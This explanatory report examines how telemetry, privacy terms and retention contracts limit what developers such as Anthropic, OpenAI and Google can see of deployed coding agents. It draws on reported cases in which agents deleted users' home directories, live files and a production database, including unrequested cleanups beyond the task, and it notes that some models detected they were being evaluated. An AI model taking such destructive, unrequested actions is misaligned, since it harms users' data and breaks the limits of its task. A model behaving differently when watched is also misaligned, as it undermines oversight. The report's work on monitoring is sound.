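# Privacy and data-retention limits on what AI developers can observe about deployed agents

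## Agents, telemetry and the parties who hold the records

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or calling other services. Companies now sell agents that write software, answer customers and manage cloud systems. Model developers, regulators and outside researchers want to know how often those agents do something unsafe in ordinary use. The evidence is hard to assemble because much of it sits on users' machines, contracts require some of the rest to be deleted, and privacy commitments stop developers' staff from reading some of what they keep. A claim such as "unsafe actions are rare" therefore depends a good deal on whose records are available to examine.

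### A deletion at a bank

Suppose a software engineer at a bank asks the coding agent on her work laptop to clear out some old test folders, and the agent's command also deletes her home directory, which holds nearly all her own files. The command comes from a real case reported by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a weblog about language models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` on a user's Mac. `rm -rf` deletes everything under the names that follow it without asking for confirmation, and `~/` is shorthand for the home directory. The cause was found afterwards in the user's log.

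The engineer knows that the event at the bank happened to her once, but she may restore a backup and tell nobody. Anyone else who wants to count the event needs a record of it. Several kinds of record exist, and people often confuse them.

The deletion was one *tool call*, a request by the model to use a tool. It was part of a *session*, the linked sequence of prompts, model outputs and tool calls that makes up one piece of agent work. The session's *transcript* is its stored text, including the results that the tools returned. A deletion command looks much the same whether or not anybody wanted it, so a reader has to compare this one with the engineer's request to see that it was wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to its models. Anthropic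 had no reliable way to join those calls into sessions. It could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own product.

The engineer's prompt, the command and the names of the lost files are *content*, meaning what was said and done. *Metadata* is data about the session, such as its time, its error codes and its count of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A deletion that succeeds usually returns no error, so the metadata from the session in which she lost her files could look like that of a short session that used few tokens and had no problems.

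*Telemetry* is any record of an agent's operation that reaches the *developer*, the company that makes the model and often the agent product too. It includes *client metrics*, the usage and error data that the installed program sends separately from its requests to the model. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies* described the metrics from Claude Code as covering latency, reliability and usage patterns, with no code or file paths, and users could switch them off. *Inference traffic* consists of the prompts and outputs that must pass through the model's servers for the agent to work. When an agent deletes files on a bank's laptop, for example, the model composes the command on a server, the laptop runs it, and the result goes back to the model so that it can choose the next step. The command crosses the server even if the bank has disabled every optional metric.

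*Retention* is the length of time a party keeps a record. Copies of the same session can have different retention periods, so whether a transcript still exists depends on which copy is meant. An August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data usage* said that Claude Code might keep sessions on the user's own machine for up to 30 days, a period the user could change, while the company's servers kept no chat transcripts for organisations with zero data retention. Under that arrangement, the developer does not store prompts and outputs after it returns the response, with stated exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, however, gives a default of six years for transcripts of local sessions that come under its Compliance API, a service through which organisations can retrieve records of their staff's use.

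Even a complete transcript has limits. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for watching agents at the level of the operating system, points out that an agent's log of its own steps does not show what the programs it started actually do. In a case that TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reported in September 2026, an agent cleaned out a test copy of a project that contained 614 Windows "junctions", folders that point somewhere else on the disk. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. The transcript would have included the agent's admission, because it noticed the mistake and told the user, but would otherwise have recorded a routine cleanup.

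### Who holds what

Five parties may hold some record of the deletion at the bank.

| Party | What it typically holds | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | The transcript on the laptop, the damaged disk, and knowledge of what she wanted | Any view of other people's sessions |
| Employer | Security logs and backups, plus agent activity if it has set up an export | Sessions that staff run on personal accounts |
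| Maker of the agent product | Client metrics, account data and often the traffic it relays to the model | The state of the disk afterwards |
| Cloud provider | Inference traffic where it serves the model itself, or logs of the calls an agent makes to systems it hosts | What the user asked for, if it only hosts the systems |
| Model developer | Inference traffic that it receives directly, for as long as its terms allow | The state of the disk, and traffic that stays with another provider |

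One company often holds several of these roles. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model behind it, so the third and fifth rows can be the same company. In other cases, each role belongs to a different company. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, with a single call. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the database was hosted by a cloud provider called Railway. Railway could have logged the call, but the reasoning that led to it passed through Cursor and a model server.

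The employer's row applies only if somebody has decided in advance to collect the records. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how an organisation can export usage, costs and tool activity from Claude Code through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. The bank would then have its own record of the deletion, though the developer would not receive it through this export. The user's row has exceptions too. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), which proposes a common format for records of coding agents, notes that some agents in automated build pipelines leave no local transcript.

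None of the parties in the table sees the whole event, and they have reasons not to pool their records. Local transcripts contain source code, file paths and sometimes passwords, and *Tracing the Messy Middle* adds that even simple totals per programmer could be used to rank or monitor employees. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected similar concerns for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation from three workshops and 87 papers. The barriers they list include activity logs with personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers that may block sharing altogether.

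### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers do test for this kind of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes an evaluation of whether a model can finish its task without overwriting a user's changes and data, which are planted in its working environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on avoiding overwrites and matched it on avoiding them while also completing the task. In separate tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user had asked more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

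Within days, users were reporting deleted home directories. Willison (2026) reproduced an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Sottiaux, the deletions happened most often when users gave Codex full access and ran it without a sandbox (which limits what a program can access) or automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to make a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake.

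The tests had caught the general tendency, but they could not show how many people run the agent with full access and no sandbox, and the harm depends on that number as much as on the model. People also tend to give an agent more freedom as they get used to it, and a test with fixed permissions does not capture that change. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the 750th session.

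Rao and colleagues add that a model can behave differently when it receives the same input twice, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in use. Tests can also be too small to catch rare faults. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files once in 100,000 sessions. A test of 1,000 ordinary sessions would miss the fault about 99% of the time, because (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.99. Anthropic has published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and at the supposed rate a collection of that size would contain about four such deletions. A tester can build situations that provoke the fault, as OpenAI did, and see it far more often, but the result then doesn't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

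Lawmakers have drawn the same conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits providers to keep assessing the models that pose the most serious risks after releasing them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that periodic reports may not be enough for this continued assessment, because many risks of agents appear only in the setting where they are deployed and keep changing there.

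Records from use, however, can show an action without showing whether it had real consequences. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its API sample took place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. It estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, based on what Claude, acting as the classifier, could infer from the context of each call. Privacy constraints kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

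### Three purposes of monitoring

"Monitoring" covers three jobs, and a system built for one of them may be useless for another.

Catching misuse means finding users who want the model to do harm. To do this, a developer needs content, an account to link it to, and preferably a view across many conversations, because a patient attacker spreads the work out. OpenAI's system card describes automated systems that look for such patterns. The engineer at the bank did nothing wrong, so a perfect misuse detector should not flag her session. A developer's claim that it scans all traffic for abuse therefore doesn't imply that it would notice the deletion.

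Catching unsafe actions by the agent itself requires records of the user's instruction, the permissions in force, every tool call and its result, and ideally the state of the machine afterwards. The tool calls must include those made by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent gives part of a job. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case in which the agent finished the task correctly, then began a cleanup nobody had requested and passed a wrong path to a subagent, which carried out the deletion. Finding such faults hardly depends on knowing who the user is or having a large number of cases. OpenAI identified the `$HOME` fault from what Sottiaux called "a handful of reports".

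A researcher cannot calculate the rate of unsafe actions from a handful of reports. That requires a count of unsafe actions, a count of all the sessions in which one could have occurred, and knowledge of how the sessions were sampled. It does not require names or, for many questions, human reading of the sessions, provided that an automated classifier has proved accurate. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the deletions happen "extremely rarely". That may well be true, but the statement included neither the number of deletions nor the number of full-access sessions, so outsiders cannot check it.

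### The claim under test

The claim is that privacy and data-retention limits skew the evidence about agent safety toward consumers and hobbyists. This is plausible because a bank can negotiate zero data retention and switch off optional reporting, while a hobbyist usually leaves the defaults alone. If the developer keeps only the hobbyists' sessions, any rate it computes from them describes only hobbyists.

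Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used the results to forecast how often it would break content rules once deployed. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models. These conversations were chats, but the same consent filter would work the same way on agent sessions. In Claude Code, Anthropic asks some users after a satisfaction survey whether they will upload a session transcript, but it does not ask users in organisations with zero data retention.

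Other facts fit it less well. Anthropic's API sample spans thousands of customers, meaning firms and programmers that build on its models, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls, which suggests professional use more than hobby use. The labels that separate consumers from businesses are also not always accurate. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that staff use AI services on personal accounts for some of their work, and a banker who does so looks like a consumer in the developer's data.

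Publicly reported incidents disproportionately involve individuals, but data retention may have little to do with it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* concerns an investor who announced the loss of files on his own Mac. The deletion of 48,218 files became news through a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A bank would have good reason not to disclose the same accident. If organizations' nondisclosure explains the imbalance, it will persist in public databases even if developers retain data for longer.

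Missing users distort an estimate only if they differ from the users who remain. The error that results when recorded activity differs systematically from unrecorded activity is called *selection bias*. It is separate from *coverage*, the share of activity that a dataset could have recorded. A dataset with low coverage can still give a fair rate if the two groups are alike, but even a small gap in coverage can mislead badly if the missing sessions are the dangerous ones. Banks, for example, might have a lower rate of dangerous sessions because they enforce sandboxes, or suffer worse consequences because their agents touch live systems. A change in Claude Code usage hints that the mix of users and tasks matters. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew shorter after mid-January 2026, and Anthropic hypothesized that users had come back from holiday and swapped hobby projects for more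 tightly defined work tasks. It also offered the rapid growth in users as a possible explanation.

Testing the claim starts with checking what a command-line agent sends from the laptop to its developer, then how long the contracts let the developer keep that content and who may read it. If the retained records aren't good enough to reconstruct an action like the deletion, it hardly matters whose sessions were kept. If they are, the next step is to identify which users the published data leave out and calculate how much their absence could change a rate. If it could change the rate substantially, someone has to recover the missing evidence by requiring retention, keeping the records in storage that the customer controls, or gathering evidence that never depended on the developer's logs.

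## Trace what a command-line agent sends to its developer

A command-line agent is a program that the user installs and runs in a terminal, a window for typing text commands. Examples include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. People call these agents "local" because their commands run on the user's own machine, but the model usually runs on a remote server. Anthropic states in the May 2026 version of its data-usage page that Claude Code sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network, encrypted in transit. This encryption protects the text from eavesdroppers, but the server must decrypt the text so the model can process it.

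### The path of one command

The bank engineer's deletion passes through six steps. "Client" in the table means the installed program, as opposed to the model.

| Step | On the laptop | Across the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt | The engineer asks for some old test folders to go | Nothing |
| 2. Model request | The client combines her words with standing instructions and project notes | The combined text goes to the model's server |
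| 3. Proposed tool call | The client checks the command against its permission rules | `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` arrives from the server |
| 4. Execution | The laptop deletes the files | Nothing, for this command |
| 5. Result | The client captures whatever the command printed | The captured text goes to the server in the next request |
| 6. Transcript | The client saves the exchange to disk | Nothing |

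The request in step 2 contains more than the sentence she typed. Anthropic's *Environment variables*, in a September 2026 version, lists switches that remove some of the additions, which suggests what the client normally includes. One addition is a snapshot from git, the version-control program, showing which files have changed. Another is the text of any CLAUDE.md files, where users keep notes for the agent. The names of some of the bank's files can therefore reach the server before the agent has run anything. The model also keeps no memory between requests, so the client resends the earlier conversation each time.

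In step 3, the server sends the command before anyone has decided whether to run it. Claude Code's users can set rules for which tools need approval, as Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes, and a user who reads the command may refuse it. The server receives the refusal only in the next request, if there is one. If the engineer approves the deletion but closes the terminal a second later, the server has a proposed command with no result, and that traffic doesn't show whether the files were deleted.

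The result sent back to the model in step 5 is nearly empty, because `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. Deleting a file therefore sends the server only the command, whereas reading the file would send its contents. Similarly, if a program writes its output to disk and prints nothing, the server receives that output only if the agent later opens the file.

Other events happen outside the loop, on the laptop or beyond it, and the model's server receives information about them only if somebody mentions them or a later tool call returns it. A test script might send real emails to customers while printing "passed". The engineer might rewrite half of the agent's code by hand the next morning, so anyone judging the code from the session would be judging a version the bank never used. She may also delete a file from another window, and to the agent the file would seem to have vanished.

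The transcript in step 6 is the fullest record of the conversation on the user's side. Claude Code keeps it as plain text under `~/.claude/projects/` for 30 days by default. Because that folder is inside the home directory, a command that deletes `~/` can also delete the transcript of its own session and those of every other recent session on the machine. The record can survive, as in Willison's case, where the user found the command in a log afterwards. If it doesn't survive and there is no backup, the only full copy of the conversation is whatever the model's server kept.

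### What the client reports on the side

Anthropic says that Claude Code's client metrics leave out code and file paths. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's page, these metrics went to Statsig, an outside analytics service, in 2025; the May 2026 version describes a connection to Anthropic itself. Error reports go to Sentry, an outside error-monitoring service, and can be turned off separately. Anthropic's description of these reports covers only encryption and how to opt out. Error messages in general often quote file names, so it would be rash to assume that the reports also leave out code and file paths.

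Anthropic would learn little about the deletion from either channel, because the command raised no error and a metric without file paths doesn't show whether the target was `tests/` or `~/`.

Anthropic receives session content through these feedback channels only when the user chooses to send it. The `/feedback` command sends a copy of the full conversation, including code, and can also open an issue in the public repository. A satisfaction survey rating includes no part of the session, though choosing "Dismiss" is also recorded as a response. The client then separately asks some users for their transcript. If they agree, it uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents and the raw session log from disk. Before uploading, it removes text that matches known patterns for API keys and tokens (the passwords that programs use), but leaves source code and file contents as they are.

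This upload is about as good a record for studying unsafe actions as a laptop can provide. It includes the subagents' work, so it could expose a fault like the one eWeek reported, in which a main agent passed a wrong path to its subagent. But Anthropic does not request it from organisations that have zero data retention or have disabled product feedback by policy, or from users who have switched off what Anthropic calls nonessential traffic. Switching off metrics also removes the survey that leads to the request. Of everything in the data path, these exclusions best support the claim that the evidence leans toward consumers, because a careful employer can block the uploads for everyone, while a hobbyist has to find the setting. Even without these exclusions, the uploads would be a poor basis for estimating a rate, because nobody knows whether users who have just lost files are more or less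 likely to share a session than users whose work went well.

### Defaults depend on who sells the model

A bank can buy access to Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud instead of from Anthropic, and Claude Code's defaults depend on the seller. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Feature availability* listed telemetry and error reporting as off by default on all four cloud routes, which matches the more detailed list from May.

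| How the bank reaches Claude | Metrics and error reports to Anthropic | Who operates the service that receives the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude subscription or Anthropic API key | On | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Off | Anthropic, through its own API |
| Microsoft Foundry | Off | Anthropic, on Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform (also called Vertex AI) | Off | Google |
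| Amazon Bedrock | Off | Amazon |

The two right-hand columns differ for some platforms. A bank that uses Foundry sends Anthropic no client metrics by default, but its prompts and the model's commands run through infrastructure that Anthropic operates. On both Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic can receive the session even when telemetry is off.

The defaults can also differ when a company builds Claude Code into its own product and manages the connection to the model itself. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.126 such a host can set a variable that turns metrics on by default for Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry. Error reports and `/feedback` stay off by default. An engineer who uses the agent through such a product may not know that the host has changed the default.

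Rating surveys and a safety check on web pages also run by default on every route. Before Claude Code fetches a page, the check sends the page's hostname (`example.com`, say, without the rest of the address) to Anthropic, which compares it with a blocklist. A bank using Bedrock would reveal to Anthropic which sites its agents were about to visit, but not what they did there. The check can be turned off separately.

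### What opting out removes

A single variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, turns off most of Claude Code's side channels. Anthropic's September 2026 description lists automatic updates, telemetry, error reports, `/feedback`, release notes and several availability checks. Model requests stay on because the agent can't work without them.

Other settings also do less than users sometimes expect. If a consumer declines to let Anthropic train on her sessions, that changes what Anthropic may do with the text and how long it keeps it, but her client still sends Anthropic the text. Zero data retention likewise governs storage after the response and doesn't prevent transmission.

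Setting the variable to any value, including `0` or `false`, switches the traffic off. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, which disables only the metrics, works the same way, so a programmer who sets it to `0` to turn reporting back on has kept it off. Some of the users missing from Anthropic's metrics may have opted out by accident.

Most users missing from the metrics are probably missing because somebody else made the decision. An administrator can set these variables in a managed settings file that applies to the whole organisation and overrides individual choices. A project can also set them in a settings file shared by everyone working on it. Opt-outs therefore tend to come in groups. One decision at the bank might remove thousands of engineers from the metrics, while the same number of hobbyists would have to opt out one by one.

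The broad variable also stops automatic updates, so a site that opts out this way may run older versions of the agent unless its administrators install new ones themselves. If a developer fixes a dangerous fault and then sees the error rate fall among users who send data, the rate may not have fallen at the sites that opted out.

### Codex, Gemini CLI and Zed

OpenAI separates metrics from content in much the same way. According to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex periodically sends the company anonymous usage and health data unless the user sets `enabled = false` under `[analytics]`. OpenAI's long list of these metrics includes counts of tool calls by tool and success, the outcomes of approval requests, and the number of times users undid something. Metrics that name a tool use an internal name such as `shell` and omit the actual command. The `$HOME` deletions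 that Sottiaux described would probably appear as successful calls to `shell`, indistinguishable from a harmless folder listing.

Every Codex metric includes the sign-in method, the model and the program's version. The sandbox setting isn't one of these common fields, but another metric reports features whose values differ from their defaults, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could use client metrics to count the sessions with full access and no sandbox. OpenAI didn't give this denominator when it said the deletions are extremely rare.

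Codex's `/feedback` command is available by default, but administrators can disable it. The user must confirm before the command sends anything. According to *Codex Telemetry*, a document on the program's reporting, a user who agrees to include logs sends the most recent ones from the session, up to about 4 MiB. Codex also saves transcripts locally under `~/.codex` by default. The detailed export of prompts and tool results to a firm's own monitoring system is separate from both the feedback command and the local transcripts, and is off by default. According to AWS's guide to Codex, a firm can set up telemetry to Amazon's monitoring service whichever model provider it uses.

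Gemini CLI's usage statistics are on by default too. According to an August 2026 version of Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, they cover the names of tools, whether each call succeeded and how long it took, but not the arguments or the returned data. Google also records the approval mode, meaning how much the agent may do without asking. This is useful for safety work because it would let Google count the sessions in which users had approved every action in advance, though it wouldn't show what the agent did in them. Users can turn the statistics off with the `usageStatisticsEnabled` setting.

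Google's statement that it does not log the content of prompts or responses applies only to the usage statistics. According to a 2025 reply on Google's developer forum, under the heading *Gemini CLI free tier privacy policy*, Google collected prompts, related code, generated output and code edits on the free tier, and used them to improve its products. This is consistent with the logging statement because the content went through the service that runs the model. The terms for that service depend on how a person gets access, even though the program on the laptop can be the same. Google's *Gemini CLI* licence and privacy page lists one privacy notice for personal Google accounts, another for companies with an Enterprise licence, and further terms for API keys, which differ between paid and unpaid use.

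Gemini CLI's user base has also changed. Google announced that from 18 June 2026 the program would stop serving free-tier users and subscribers to its consumer plans, Google AI Pro and Ultra. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) quotes the company as saying that organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences and users with paid API keys keep access. Google's statistics from Gemini CLI since then should lean toward businesses and paying programmers, which is the opposite of the tilt under test. In a chart that spans June 2026, an apparent change in behaviour might only reflect the loss of the other users.

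Consumers are due to move to a successor, Antigravity CLI. *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) describes the platform behind it as having a "server-side harness", which is the software that runs the loop between model and tools. If more of that loop runs on Google's servers, more of the record of consumers' use could end up there. Whether Google keeps that record depends on its terms, which can't be determined from the announcement of a new architecture.

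Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its client sends usage metrics and crash reports, both of which users can disable. The metrics include the extensions of opened files (such as `.py`), the features in use and facts about the project such as its number of files. Zed says they contain no code. When someone uses Zed's hosted AI service, its servers also collect metadata such as token counts for billing and rate limiting, and users of the service can't opt out of this. Zed doesn't store prompts or code unless the user shares feedback or agrees to contribute training data for its code-completion feature. On the business plan, an administrator can forbid both kinds of sharing for the whole organisation.

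Zed's promise covers only Zed, so if another company supplies the model, that company also handles the prompt under its own terms. The same applies to any agent product that passes requests on, as Cursor did in the PocketOS case. Anyone who wants to know where a session's data went has to ask each company involved.

Users can also partly check the documentation against the software's behaviour. Zed has a command that opens a log of the telemetry it has sent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's debugging log labels messages about the company's own telemetry separately from failures in an export that the customer has set up. These tools show what the client sends besides model requests, but not what a server does with those requests.

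### When the agent runs in the developer's cloud

Some agents run on machines that the developer manages. With Claude Code on the web, Anthropic copies the user's repository (the project's folder of code and its history) to a virtual machine it manages, and the agent works there. A proxy logs outgoing network traffic for auditing and to prevent abuse. Session data fall under the same policies as in local use, but far more of the agent's activity happens on equipment that Anthropic controls. If the agent ran the same `rm -rf` command there, the damaged disk would be Anthropic's, and the company could in principle compare the files before and after.

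In the cloud, though, the agent would have wrecked only a copy of the project, which the engineer could clone again, and her home directory would be safe on her laptop. A proxy handles GitHub credentials, so they never enter the virtual machine. The agent can still do harm, for example by pushing bad code to a shared repository. But a low rate of destructive deletions in the cloud would be weak evidence about the rate on laptops, where the agent works alongside the user's only copies of files.

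The users of Claude Code on the web are also a selected group, because it requires a Claude subscription. According to Anthropic, customers who come through Bedrock, Google's platform, Foundry or an ordinary API key can't use it. Remote Control looks similar because the user steers a session from another device, but the work stays on the user's machine, so the local data path applies.

### When the model runs on the user's own machine

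In the opposite arrangement, the agent uses an open-weight model on the user's own computer, and the data stays there. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Codex has a mode that connects the agent to a model served by Ollama or LM Studio, two programs that run models on a personal computer. Steps 2 and 5 still happen, but the "server" is another process on the same laptop. The model's developer need not receive any data and may not know that the session took place.

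In *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, Sung ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, with a model under Ollama and added print statements to Ollama to see the requests and responses. He could then examine the prompts, the tool calls and the work passed to subagents. He was able to do this because he operated the model server, and any other operator of such a server could do the same.

Using a local model doesn't automatically stop the agent program from sending data to its developer. OpenAI's descriptions of Codex's local mode and default metrics don't say that local mode turns the metrics off, so a user who wants no contact should also disable analytics. Anthropic doesn't list local models among the routes where Claude Code's metrics are off by default, and the hostname check before web fetches runs with any model provider. The agent's developer could therefore learn that someone is using its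 program with a model it has never served, while the model's developer learns nothing.

### The deletion in five configurations

What the developer received in the engineer's case depends on which configuration her laptop was using, and she may not have been using the account she thinks she was. If an Anthropic API key is present in her environment, Claude Code can use it in place of her subscription even though she is logged in. In an interactive session it asks her to approve the key once, but in automated runs it uses the key without asking. A leftover environment variable can also send requests to Google's cloud. The same person on the same laptop can therefore appear as a consumer and as a commercial customer at different times on the same day.

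The first four rows of the table describe Claude Code with default settings, and the third-party cloud is Amazon Bedrock. In the last row, the developer is the company that published the model.

| Configuration | Prompt, deletion command and returned result | Client metrics and error reports | Transcript from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer plan | Reach the developer | On | Possible through `/feedback` or after a survey |
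| Commercial API, standard terms | Reach the developer | On | Possible, unless the organisation disables it |
| Zero data retention | Reach the developer, which doesn't store them after responding, with stated exceptions | On; Anthropic lists no exception | No request after a survey |
| Third-party cloud | Go to the cloud provider | Off, unless a host has turned metrics on | `/feedback` off; ratings still on |
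| Local open-weight model | Stay on the laptop | None to the model's developer; the agent's maker may receive some | None, unless the user sends it by other means |

In no row can the developer confirm that the home directory is gone, unless the agent looks and reports back.

The first two rows provide very little support for the claim about consumers. A hobbyist on a monthly plan and a bank on the standard API send Anthropic the same kinds of content, through the same steps, with the same metrics switched on. The zero-retention customer also sends this content, and the developer's systems could in principle examine the deletion command as it passed. Any difference in the evidence that survives for these three customers has to come from the storage terms and from who agrees to share a transcript.

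Keeping logs for longer would not let Anthropic see the bank's sessions, because that traffic went to Amazon through Bedrock. Large regulated firms seem likely to prefer buying models through a cloud they already use. If they do, they will be underrepresented in the developer's own records.

But developers can't observe hobbyists who use the setup in the last row. Sung tried Claude Code through Ollama partly because it didn't require a paid subscription, and people who tinker with agents at home have the same reason to run a free model, besides any wish for privacy. No developer receives the commands their agents run. Their sessions may also be among the least supervised, because no employer requires them to use a sandbox.

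## Read the contract: how long content is kept and who may look at it

A hobbyist and a bank engineer who both use Claude Code with its default settings send Anthropic the same kinds of content, but their contracts determine what Anthropic may do with it. Permissions to receive a session, store it, read it and train a model on it are separate, and a customer can grant one without granting the next.

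Under zero data retention (ZDR), for example, Anthropic receives the bank's deletion command but normally may not store it. Even when Anthropic stores content, its staff may not be able to read it. Anthropic requires 30-day retention by default for conversations with its Covered Models, but according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no staff can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. Permission to read content also doesn't necessarily include permission to train on it. A Claude Code user who shares a transcript after a satisfaction survey lets Anthropic look at it and keep it for up to six months, but Anthropic says it cannot train models on it.

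A developer can estimate how often agents delete the wrong files even if it isn't allowed to train on the sessions. But training permission still affects what evidence is available, because Anthropic keeps a consumer's sessions much longer if the consumer allows training.

### The standing terms

The table below gives the ordinary retention periods for content, before exceptions. Anthropic's terms come mainly from *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumers, and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, which covers commercial customers. OpenAI's ChatGPT terms come from *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and its API terms come from its developer documentation.

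| Account | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer who allows training | Up to 5 years, with identifying details removed | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Consumer who declines training | 30 days for Claude Code sessions | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Team plan (OpenAI now calls its version Business) | 30 days for Claude Code; saved chats until somebody deletes them | Each user decides; up to 30 days after deletion |
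| Enterprise plan | 30 days for Claude Code; saved chats indefinitely, unless the organisation sets a period | Administrators decide; up to 30 days after deletion |
| API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features keep content longer |
| API, Modified Abuse Monitoring | (an OpenAI arrangement) | No content in abuse-monitoring logs; features may still store it |
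| ZDR | Nothing after the response, with exceptions | Nothing after the response, with exceptions |

Anthropic keeps saved Enterprise chats indefinitely by default, according to its *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. An organisation that sets its own period can't go below 30 days. For consumers, Anthropic introduced the five-year retention period in 2025. It applies only to chats and coding sessions that a user starts or resumes with the training setting on, so it excludes older sessions that were never reopened.

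A bank using Anthropic's API on standard terms should assume that Anthropic has its prompts for up to 30 days. In its commercial retention policy, Anthropic says that it automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them. This seems to conflict with its API retention page, where it says that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. The commercial policy applies because the API page refers readers to it for standard retention outside special arrangements such as ZDR, and the sentence about not retaining content appears among commitments about how Anthropic designs individual features. The API page also describes a switch, labelled "Standard data retention (30-day retention)", that a ZDR customer can use to restore retention for one part of its organisation. A researcher shouldn't count on all 30 days, since "within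 30 days" allows earlier deletion.

These periods matter most when a developer wants to study past sessions. Suppose that in June Anthropic finishes a classifier that recognises accidental deletions of home directories. If its contracts allow this use, it could run the classifier on sessions from late May, both from API customers and from consumers who declined training. For January, it would still have the sessions of consumers who allowed training, but hardly any ordinary API traffic. A study of a whole year would therefore overrepresent consumers heavily, even if a study of recent weeks might do so only slightly.

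One large exception is local transcripts under the Compliance API, which are kept for six years by default, longer than any consumer's ordinary sessions. If the organisation has set a finite retention period, that applies instead. The service doesn't capture sessions under ZDR. Holding these transcripts for a customer doesn't by itself entitle Anthropic to study them.

Anthropic says it may anonymise or de-identify consumers' personal data for research or statistics and then keep it for longer, while it may anonymise organisations' data for those purposes if the customer's contract permits it. This difference supports the claim about consumers better than the 30-day periods do, because a bank can refuse permission when it negotiates its contract, whereas a hobbyist has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic doesn't say how many commercial contracts include this permission, but its study of nearly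 a million API tool calls shows that it analyses at least some commercial traffic.

The rules on training follow a similar division. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customers' content, and OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let a commercial customer opt in to training through a Development Partner Program, which also lets Anthropic use the data more generally in connection with its products. Firms that join probably have fewer secrets in their code than a bank does, so their sessions would be a poor substitute for a bank's.

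### Modified Abuse Monitoring

OpenAI stores API content for two reasons. Its abuse-monitoring logs, which help it enforce its policies, may contain prompts, responses and automated classifier results. *Application state* is content that a feature saves to work, such as an earlier conversation saved so that the customer's program can continue it. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes customer content from the logs, with rare exceptions for images and files, but does not affect application state. ZDR removes the same content from the logs and stops OpenAI's main text services from saving responses, even if the customer's software requests storage.

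Suppose the bank had built its own agent on OpenAI's Responses API, which by default stores response data for at least 30 days. If the bank had Modified Abuse Monitoring and left that default unchanged, the deletion command could still be on OpenAI's servers, though not in the logs OpenAI uses for monitoring. With ZDR, the command would normally be in neither place. An analyst who hears that a customer has "opted out of monitoring" needs to find out which of the two arrangements the customer has and which features its software uses.

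OpenAI must approve customers for either arrangement and can withdraw it for particular models. It makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. Some of the monitoring therefore becomes the customer's job, and OpenAI doesn't necessarily learn what the customer finds.

Approval also affects which countries the logs cover. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its API data in Australia, Canada, Japan or several other countries must have Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. In Europe, OpenAI also accepts two newer arrangements under which it retains some content. American customers can have their data stored in the United States without any of these. Firms elsewhere that insist on local storage are therefore likely to be missing from the logs, whatever their business, and a safety rate calculated from the remaining data could overrepresent American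 customers as well as consumers.

### What zero data retention leaves out

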